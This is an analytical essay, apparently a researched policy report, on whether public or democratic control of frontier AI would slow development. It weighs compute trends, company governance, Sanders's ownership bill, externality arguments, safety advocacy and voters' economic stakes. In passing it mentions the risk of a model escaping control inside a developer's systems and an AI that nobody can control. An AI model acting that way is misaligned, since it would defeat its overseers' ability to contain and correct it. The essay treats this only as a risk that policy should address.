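# Would democratic control of AI development slow the frontier?

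## Who sets the pace of frontier AI, and what democratic control would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Building one takes a very large computing budget, so only a handful of developers do it. In September 2026, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), but no public body is responsible for deciding how fast it should develop. Company boards, investors, chip suppliers and a few officials set the pace, often through decisions about other things.

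The public might slow AI development if it had control, but people who say in a survey that AI is moving too fast don't have to live with the consequences of a delay. In a real delay, income and medical advances would come later, and the country might lose its lead over a rival state. Voters who faced those consequences might choose a speed close to the present one.

### Computing power, money and research

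Developers train a model by running a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months while the model learns from data. More computing has consistently produced better models. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in training compute (the computing used to train a frontier language model) at fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how much computing five leading developers had at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

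Few developers could pay for this out of their own profits. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of spending on computing infrastructure when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Much of the money came through a company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion to that company. Broadcom, which profits when those chips sell, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit growth in the near term.

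Research is harder to see from outside. Better algorithms, data and training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks these gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of the gains, all roughly three to four times a year. If a law froze the computing allowed for a training run and research continued at the lower of those rates, a run at the limit would be worth about three of the original runs after one year and nine after two. Research also needs computing for experiments, though, so a limit broad enough to cover those experiments would slow research too. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI has estimated that most of what OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024 went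 on research and experiments, which a law that counted only final training runs would miss.

### Who decides now

Formal authority over a developer's pace lies with its board and, behind it, whoever elects the board. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 shows how few people that can be. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the seven co-founders will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. A separate trust with seats for five trustees elects a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anybody may buy the ordinary shares, but the company warns that buyers will generally be unable to change the outcome of any vote, so a citizen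 could not gain a say in Anthropic's pace by buying them.

Lenders and suppliers have indirect control over training runs because they decide whether the necessary chips and buildings will exist. Their terms also limit the developer's flexibility, since Anthropic owes five years of lease payments whether or not it trains anything new. Epoch AI lists regulation among the uncertainties for which lenders usually want a higher return, so a credible prospect of a slowdown law would probably make the build-out more expensive even before it passed.

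Governments can stop a model outright, as the US administration did in June 2026. It used export controls, which restrict the technology that foreigners may receive, to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company said it had to switch off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the limits eighteen days later, on June 30, after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The officials acted on security grounds and had no target for the overall speed of AI development.

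But as customers, governments push for faster development. The Odyssean Institute, a group that promotes citizen deliberation, points to a $200 million contract under which OpenAI develops frontier capabilities for the US Defense Department. The contract is small compared with OpenAI's annualized revenue, which had passed $25 billion by February 2026, and it probably gives the department early access more than influence over the pace.

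### Four forms of democratic control

Democratic control means any arrangement in which the public, directly or through people it can remove, can decide what AI developers may build and when. The June order only just qualifies, because voters can remove a president's party from office but had no direct say in the order. The four main forms of democratic control differ a good deal in what they could require of developers.

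Rules made by elected governments are the broadest form of democratic control because they bind every developer in the country, whoever owns it. A legislature can require safety tests before release, license large training runs, temporarily ban them, or refuse permits for data centres. It can also let an agency set the details and update them as the technology changes.

In a direct vote, the electorate answers a written question. The result can be binding, but this method suits yes-or-no questions better than setting technical thresholds. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans could use direct votes only to do what a state or town has the power to do. State voters might regulate developers within the state, while town voters could do little more than refuse a data centre. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley distrusts such local votes, arguing that majority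 control over everything a town builds lets the majority impose its own values. Masley gives the example of a town, 80% Catholic, voting on whether its Muslim minority may build a mosque. On this view, the wishes of the roughly one in four Americans who say they use chatbots daily count too. Yet Masley accepts that people may demand unusual intervention against AI's largest dangers, including existential ones they never agreed to, and much of the argument for slowing the frontier concerns these dangers.

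A citizens' panel works more like a jury. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, and the members hear evidence, debate it and make a recommendation or a decision. A panel has only the power over a training run that a law or contract gives it, which so far is usually none.

Public ownership means that a state or other public body owns all or part of a developer and has a say in its decisions, a right to a share of its profits, or both. An owner with enough votes could replace directors, cancel a training run or hold back a release without waiting for a new safety law. But its authority covers only that company, so a privately owned competitor may carry on.

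Consultations run by the companies themselves fit none of these forms, though they can resemble citizens' panels. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams to test ways of gathering the public's views on how AI models should behave. The Odyssean Institute points out that the teams were purely advisory and that their experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about what to release. Anthropic went further in its work with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group. A representative sample of Americans wrote and chose principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic used them in one part of training. But participants were asked only how the chatbot should behave, not whether or when Anthropic should train its next model.

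Google's attempt at outside scrutiny ended sooner. In an interview that Masley quotes, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman describes a nine-member ethics board that had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show it. Several members left because of a public row over one appointee, the board fell apart within a week, and Google lost interest in the idea. A board does not control a company if it cannot block anything and the company can let it lapse when it becomes a nuisance.

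The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute cites, doubts that more participation is the right remedy and would rather improve the democratic quality of ordinary administration. His view favors the first form over the third. The Odyssean Institute prefers deliberation and has its own method to promote, but it too wants the results to have legal force.

### What "slow" can mean

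Slowing the frontier means making the most capable models arrive later than they otherwise would. People also use the phrase to mean fewer or smaller training runs, later release, or less construction of data centres. A policy can bring about one of these without affecting the others.

The June export order, for example, took two models away from customers for eighteen days. It did not forbid Anthropic to train their successors, though the loss of access for foreign staff may have hindered research a little. A delay like this helps protect against criminals misusing a new model, but it does very little about the risk that a model could escape control inside the developer's own systems, because the model is already there.

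A limit on training runs has nearly the opposite effect. It delays the next model, but the developer can use its spare chips to serve customers, and data centre construction may continue as fast as before.

Construction is the slowest of the three to take effect. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million US homes, takes roughly two years to build by Epoch AI's figures. If a ban at the end of 2026 spared the sites already under way, it would hardly affect the supply of computing before late 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, a great deal of the world's AI computing sits outside the top developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all of theirs. For a time, they could get more by outbidding other tenants. A town that votes down a data centre may therefore keep it out without delaying the next frontier model.

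### Slower than what?

Slowing the frontier can mean making it advance more slowly than it does today, or more slowly than it would if the same developers were left alone. The two comparisons can give opposite answers.

If training compute grows threefold a year in 2029 under some form of public control, down from fivefold in recent years, public control might not be the cause. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. Limits on chip production might then have slowed growth to threefold even without public control.

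Comparing with today's pace can also understate how much democratic control slows development. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. If that works, developers left alone will speed up, and a public that held them to the present pace would have slowed them a great deal without anyone seeing a slowdown.

The relevant comparison is therefore between democratic control and leaving developers alone. It is also the harder one to make, because nobody can observe what the developers would have done. Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that some developers' leaders have asked for a slowdown, which President Trump has resisted for fear of China. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic would hold back only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. If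 developers are left alone, most likely none of them will slow down first.

### The proposal from critics of corporate power

Calls for public control of AI come largely from people whose main complaint is about who decides and who profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill in June 2026 to give the public half of the largest US AI companies through a one-time tax, payable in shares. In its announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" determining the technology's future. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in major companies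 more broadly, arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends". In a poll reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*, voters of both parties agreed that the public should decide AI's future and Silicon Valley billionaires should not. However, the poll's sponsor was a new organisation of Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

Others support public ownership of AI companies but not public control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that 50% was too much, as Cappelletti and Kim report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* (2026). Trump spoke of a partnership in which Americans would benefit from AI's success. A stake that pays out money but carries few votes would not let the public slow AI development, and it would give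 them a reason to want the companies to grow.

Sanders presents his bill partly as a way to control the speed of AI development: "The American people must have the ability to slow it down". If public owners would keep the present pace, the case for the bill must rest on fairness and money, and people who mainly fear the technology would need another remedy. If they would slow it, voters are entitled to know what they would lose, including part of the bill's own dividend. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a yearly payout of 5% to give each person more than $1,000. A slowdown that cut the companies' value by a fifth would reduce that payment by about $200.

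According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission's members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A commissioner could cite these goals either to delay a dangerous model or to refuse to let a company fall behind. The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts in *An End to AI Competition* that anyone could enforce this ban when the same commission pursues the same goals in every boardroom. If the ban were enforced, it might prevent the commission from having all the companies slow down together, which is the most useful thing a common owner could do to slow the frontier.

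Owning half the shares may not bring half the votes, either. Under Anthropic's planned structure, a commission that held half of the ordinary shares and no others would cast about a quarter of the votes. According to the bill's summary, companies would hand over equity "in exact proportion" to what is outstanding, but it is unclear how that would apply to a founders' share, since only one exists.

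## The case that voters would slow AI down

People who expect democratic control to slow the frontier reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers and their investors take most of the gain from speed, while everyone shares the risk. Developers therefore choose a faster pace than the public would.
2. The public wants more caution than developers practise.
3. Democratic control would carry that wish into decisions about what developers may build and when.
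4. So the most capable models would arrive later.

If voters want caution for any reason and get their way, AI slows down, so the conclusion doesn't strictly need the economic claim at the top. But people may drop a preference they expressed in a survey once it requires a sacrifice. The economic claim implies that slower AI is in most people's interest, which is a reason to think they would keep this preference.

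### Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that doesn't pay for a harm will usually cause too much of it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to frontier development, where it says firms keep the private gains but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about scaling and release. It also counts public fear as a cost, which society bears even if the catastrophe never comes. Lawsuits might make companies pay for some harms afterwards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

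A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a developer can release a model early by skipping six months of testing. Early release is worth $10 billion to the world, of which the developer keeps $4 billion. It also adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion, an expected loss of $20 billion. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so if this one is worth $200 billion, its owners bear at most 1% of the disaster's cost.

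| | Developer | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $4bn | $6bn | $10bn |
| Expected loss | $0.2bn | $19.8bn | $20bn |
| Net | +$3.8bn | −$13.8bn | −$10bn |

The developer releases early, and the world is $10 billion worse off on average. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or wrong about the odds. On these figures, the developer would release early if the chance of disaster were anything below 2%, but the world would gain only if it were below 0.05%.

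*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) puts the same gap into a formula, for firms that risk security breaches when they deploy more capable AI. If a breach has probability *p* and causes losses of *L* to the firm and *eL* to outsiders, the expected loss to society is (1 + *e*)*pL*, but the firm counts only *pL*. In the example above, *e* is 99. A firm in this model may hold back because it fears breaches and still deploy more than is best for society, so a developer's visible caution doesn't prove that it is cautious enough.

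The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. With a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the expected loss falls to $2 billion and the world gains $8 billion from the early release. People other than the developer also benefit from a release. If early release were worth $30 billion to the world and the developer still kept only $4 billion, voters should want the model early even at the original odds. The argument therefore holds only if the harm that developers ignore is larger than the benefit they ignore. Someone who thinks frontier models are fairly safe can accept the reasoning about externalities and still conclude that developers are too slow.

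Extinction is an unusual externality because it would kill the developers too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to build human-level AI, therefore assumes that the downside falls equally on every racer. On that assumption, an executive has as much to lose as any voter but more to gain. A founder may make billions, while a voter gets better software and possibly loses a job. *The Perpetual Technological Cage* argues that superintelligence should be built only under a global consensus, partly because everybody would otherwise share the risks but not the upside.

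### The critics of corporate power

Two groups that argue for public control over the pace of AI have been at odds for years. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an apparent conflict between people concerned mainly with AI's immediate harms and people more concerned with what powerful AI may do in future.

The AI Now Institute, a US research group, concentrates on immediate harms. In its report *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) borrow the phrase "gain for me, loss for thee" from older criticism of shareholder capitalism. By losses they mean lower wages, surveillance at work, prices that an algorithm sets for each customer, and data-centre tax exemptions that take money from schools and roads. Because they believe these things are already happening, their case doesn't depend on estimates of the chance of disaster.

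They call worker organising the clearest path to protection, and want "bright-line rules" against the most harmful uses that don't depend on companies evaluating themselves. They also want to reject the industry's present course on large-scale AI. Only this last aim would directly affect the frontier. A union that defeats a tracking system, or a state that bans personalised prices, doesn't affect the next training run unless the lost revenue makes it harder to finance.

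In June 2025 the report claimed that large-scale AI lacked a consistent revenue stream, which OpenAI's sales have since disproved. But the report also said that its objection holds whether or not the technology works. The objection probably gets stronger if the technology works, since a model that does a job better threatens more wages.

Socialist writers share the complaint but disagree about the remedy. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the public should own AI because AI companies built it from humanity's collective work. A reply in the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), rejects public ownership on the grounds that investors fund AI to cheapen labour and a new owner wouldn't change that. A third Jacobin article, *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), treats who owns AI and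 who makes decisions about it as separate questions. Its writer wouldn't leave those decisions to elected officials either, and would begin by asking whom AI affects and how deeply.

Two 2026 Jacobin articles that support democratic control of AI disagree about slowing it as a goal. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* supports a moratorium on data centres (a ban for a set time or until some condition is met), but as leverage to force democratic control. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls blocking construction a tempting shortcut that won't produce democratic oversight. Both articles support democratic control for its own sake, and neither says the public must use it to slow AI.

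### The safety advocates

Speed matters much more to people who fear that AI could kill everyone, yet many of them spent years trying to design safe superhuman AI and dismissed the idea of delaying the dangerous kind. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace's definition of slowing covers less progress overall, a shift of effort from risky work to safer work, and a halt to some kinds of system until there is strong confidence in their safety. Grace argues that even a couple of years' delay would be worth having, because safety research would continue and both geopolitics and public opinion could change in the meantime. The essay's conclusion is a guess that some attempts to slow AI would be worthwhile.

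Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, took the idea to the public. The group campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier development until "representative oversight" is in place, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*. Elmore wants companies to have to prove that a model is safe before they build it, whereas now others have to prove that it is dangerous. Much of Elmore's criticism targets other safety advocates. In a June 2025 comment in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore accused effective altruists, whose movement supplies much of the field's money and staff, of seeing themselves as a technocratic elite and not as "humble grassroots organizers". When the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic that November, Elmore publicly replied with one word, "Sellout", according to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

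The most prominent document to join safety with public consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, launched on October 22, 2025 (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). It defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

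The institute published a poll alongside it in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That is too strong, since the 95% may include people who are unsure or who want only light rules.

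The Statement would give the public a veto but not full control, since voters could keep the prohibition after scientists were satisfied but could not lift it before then. Both conditions can only delay superintelligence, so a person can sign without a view on whether voters would choose to slow AI. The prohibition would not cover weaker systems, and several signatories say they want powerful AI tools for medicine and science. The prohibition would slow the frontier only once developers came close enough to superintelligence for the law to stop them.

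### Where their aims part

A fast but accountable AI industry would satisfy some critics of corporate power. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* assumes that the United States should lead in AI, and asks only whether that leadership will be accountable to democratic institutions. Grace, by contrast, could accept a slowdown in which the public had no part, and guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would bring about a decent one.

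The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who warn of existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the AI industry, by making flawed systems look all-powerful and feeding the idea of an arms race with China. It adds that the warnings have narrowed the debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. In November 2026 the institute was still distinguishing real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

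The charge has some merit. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) recall in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both companies began with developers who feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI. But ordinary people don't seem to treat worries about catastrophe and worries about immediate harms as competing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on how to campaign, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms.

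The groups can therefore support the same bill, at least for a while. In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on AI data centres, meant to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Construction could resume once national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared the gains, and that data centres did not raise electricity prices or damage communities and the environment. Voters who care only about catastrophe would lift the ban once AI was safe, and those who care only about wages would lift it once workers had their share. Requiring all the conditions could therefore keep the ban in place longer than either group would on its own. But a generous enough deal for workers from the industry might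 take away half of the ban's support.

### From what voters want to what developers do

Both groups need a way for voters to influence developers. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders relies on the proposed fund's voting shares and equal representation on each board to block harmful decisions. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that ownership could have the opposite effect, because a government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to remove regulations and encourage the use of AI, whether responsible or not.

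In the early-release example, if the public owned half the developer, it would receive half of the developer's $3.8 billion net gain. That would cut everyone else's loss from $13.8 billion to $11.9 billion, so a public that weighed the whole risk should still refuse the release. But the officials who vote the public's shares might look only at the fund's accounts, which would show a $1.9 billion gain and omit the expected loss to everyone else. Setting safety rules through a legislature avoids this particular temptation, though a government that already taxes the industry never escapes it entirely.

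### Do voters know enough?

Grace argues that voters could slow AI down even though few of them could explain how a frontier model works, because obstructing a technology takes much less understanding than building it. Badly designed rules often slow things down, usually by accident, and people who knew little about genetics still held back genetically modified crops because they disliked them. Grace gives the example of US regulators, who banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although it was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

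That example is better evidence that voters would slow AI than that letting them do so would be good policy. Ignorance makes voters more likely to delay things worth having, but hardly less able to cause delay. What they target does matter somewhat. Grace expects even poorly aimed efforts to slow AI on balance, which is plausible for a national limit on chips or training but less so for one town's refusal of a data centre.

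Voters would not have to settle the technical questions themselves. Elmore thinks the public should say what it wants a law to achieve and leave the mechanisms to legislators and experts. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, scientists would judge whether the technology is safe, and the public would decide only whether to consent. Voters who worry about AI are also roughly in line with specialists. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity.

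### Companies that cannot slow down alone

Competition, rather than greed, may set the pace of AI development. Several company heads have said they would slow down if others did, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives co-opted OpenAI and then Anthropic. If competition drives developers, a more public-spirited owner might face the same pressure and make the same choices.

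Grace's essay contains a simple game that helps here. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit. If the AI turns out safe, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. If it turns out unsafe, both players lose ten. With a 50% chance of disaster, a player can expect these results:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player refrains | 0 | −10 |
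| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. Two companies in this position would both refrain if each had a credible assurance that the other would too. At a 10% chance of disaster, however, building alone brings +7, and building alongside a rival brings −2, which still beats the −10 from refraining while the rival builds. Each company therefore builds whatever the other does, and both end up at −2 when they could have had 0 by both refraining. Grace stresses that the payoffs are made up, but with these payoffs a company is tempted to build while the other refrains whenever the chance of disaster is below 45%.

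Either way, a law that binds both companies can get them to 0. At 50%, the law may need little more than a public commitment that each company can check. At 10%, it needs inspectors and penalties, because each company would profit from cheating. The companies' inability to get to 0 on their own is therefore an argument for public control, as long as that control covers the whole industry. Public ownership of one developer would not be enough, and a fund that owned half of every large developer could help only if the ban on coordination in Sanders's ownership bill allowed it.

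Some companies might still fight such a law. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that everyone would gain from slowing down together, but that developers who expect to win may prefer the race, even though winning wouldn't protect them from an AI that nobody can control. A national law also wouldn't bind developers abroad. The moratorium bill is meant to address this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable safeguards, but the ban wouldn't affect chips those countries already have or can make themselves.

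## The case that voters would press on once delay costs them

A law that delayed frontier models could put construction workers out of work, shrink people's pensions, hold back new treatments and weaken the country's lead over China. People who expect voters to press on think these losses would quickly put pressure on governments, because voters judge them on growth and security. A party that won office by promising caution would then have the same reasons to speed up AI development as the party it replaced.

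The economics writer Noah Smith makes the economic argument in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (Noahpinion, August 2026). Smith fears that widespread bans would "choke off the main engine of U.S. growth", put many Americans out of work and shrink their retirement savings, and thinks most Americans don't realise this yet. In the long run, though, Smith would welcome limits on the resources AI uses. US officials make the security argument. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. Both remarks come from Reuters reports cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper.

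Voters might change their minds about slowing AI once the delay hurt them. They might also still want slower AI but vote out the government that delivered it, because jobs and pay mattered more to them on election day. Opinion polls can't rule out this second possibility, since the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast could stay at 64% while the party that slowed it lost office.

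### Judging governments by results

*Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz, 2014) explains that American voters largely keep or replace the president's party according to how the economy does in the election year. They don't mean to, since people told Lenz and Andrew Healy that they gave all four years of a term roughly equal weight. But when the researchers showed people graphs of the economy under an unnamed president, a strong final year made the whole term look good. Lenz suggests that if the 2008 financial crisis had arrived a year later, John McCain might have beaten Barack Obama. Voters would presumably also punish a party that caused a downturn on purpose.

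Voters may also give little credit for preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential votes in US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for relief, but it gained nothing from spending on preparedness, even though they estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Federal spending fit this pattern, with $3.05 billion a year going to relief and $195 million to preparedness. One explanation they offer is that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. Voters also wouldn't see a catastrophe that an AI slowdown had prevented.

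But much of the harm from delay would also be invisible. Workers wouldn't miss a pay rise that an unbuilt model would have brought, and nobody could say which patients a delayed model would have saved. That could change if a law held up a particular treatment that researchers were close to developing, because patients would then know what they were losing. Until then, voters would notice falling share prices and idle building sites long before missing medicines.

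Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are as short-sighted as the county results suggest. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Hearing arguments for relief hardly narrowed the gap. Voters also acted on this preference, passing ballot measures on disaster prevention as often as other ballot measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention earns few votes because voters rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

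An AI slowdown would get plenty of publicity. But the survey question was about public spending, with a reminder that taxes might rise, and losing a job is worse than a small tax increase. Also, no voter has lived through an AI catastrophe, while Americans know natural disasters firsthand. In 95% of the county results that Healy and Malhotra studied, at least one such disaster had done $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before the election.

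### The size of the economic stake

The most careful estimate of how much the AI boom adds to the US economy is smaller than descriptions of it as an engine of growth suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the rise in data-centre spending above its earlier trend, then added the boom in AI shares.

| | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
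|---|---|---|
| Data centres alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centres and share gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending levels off after 2026 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centres alone, end of 2028, if spending keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

The effects are small mainly because Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes to imports, which add nothing to US output. Still, 0.6% of GDP is about $200 billion a year, or $600 per American, and 0.3 percentage points of unemployment is roughly half a million workers.

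Other estimates are larger. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reports Furman's 2025 calculation that growth in the first half of that year would have been only 0.1%, at an annual rate, without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation removes the investment but not the imports that came with it, so it overstates how much growth the country would have lost. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) credited AI investment and the extra spending of richer shareholders with about a third of growth in late 2025. This is closer to Furman's new estimate than it seems, because if the economy grows 2% in a year, a third of that growth is less than 0.7% of GDP.

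If the boom ended and the share gains vanished, Furman's simulation implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman says this is nothing like a recession, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's headline. But he warns that this is only one model. It draws on decades of ordinary data, so it could miss a panic among the lenders who financed the data centres. Slowing AI development wouldn't necessarily end the boom. A limit on training runs would let construction continue, although investors might pay less for shares in companies that couldn't build better models.

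Losing half a point of growth is probably not enough by itself to bring down a government. If each point of growth in an election year adds one point to the vote for the president's party, a half-point slowdown that year would reduce the party's vote by half a point, which would change the result only in a very close election. The timing of the slowdown could matter more than its size. If a president signed the law in the first year of a term, the slowdown would be worst in the second and third years, and growth could be back to normal by the next presidential election. Members of Congress would have a harder time, because they face voters at the end of the second year.

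Voters may not respond to growth as such, either. Riaño and Trebbi (2026) found in *Do Voters Punish Inflation or Pay Cuts?* that falling real wages predicted Republican gains better than inflation did in US county results from 2021 to 2024. But prices still matter. In *Inflation and Incumbent Support*, Aytaç, McDowell and Steinberg (2025) prompted Americans to think about inflation days before the 2024 election, and their support for the governing party fell.

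A slowdown might help the government by easing pressure on prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that demand from data centres has been strong enough to raise overall inflation. Furman adds that the boom pushes up interest rates, which holds back housing. Slowing AI could therefore reduce growth somewhat but make mortgages cheaper. The government could also count on its own supporters to forgive a mild downturn, since Schaffner and Soler found in *Pocketbook Voting in a Polarized Era* that partisans stayed largely loyal in recent presidential elections unless they were suffering badly.

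But voters' economic stake in AI is growing. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year, compared with the roughly 2.5% that Furman reports now. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on productivity so far but think large, lasting ones are likely. If voters could afford a law that slows AI development in 2027, the same law might cost them much more in 2030.

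### Retirement savings

People with savings could lose far more on shares than in income. Lee (2026) argues in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble* that Americans' retirement money depends so heavily on about a dozen technology companies that any regulation likely to lower those companies' value is politically difficult. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* that the five largest companies make up 29% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. FitzGerald (2026), in *Do You Know How Much of Your 401(k) Is Riding*, cites a financial newsletter's broader estimate that AI-related companies make up 48%.

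If a slowdown law halved the value of the five largest companies, a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would lose $14,500. If it halved the value of every AI-related company, the loss would be $24,000. Most savers would lose less, because many retirement funds also hold bonds and foreign shares. But someone close to retirement would feel even a $10,000 loss more than a $600 fall in income.

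A small example came in September 2026, when the heads of the leading US developers called for a slowdown. AI shares fell that week, according to CFR's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with the former Treasury official Connor Martin. The S&P 500 still reached a record on October 6, perhaps because investors doubted that anybody would slow down. The index then fell 11.6% by late November, but that is weak evidence of how markets would react to a slowdown law, because the fall coincided with a struggle over who would run Nvidia.

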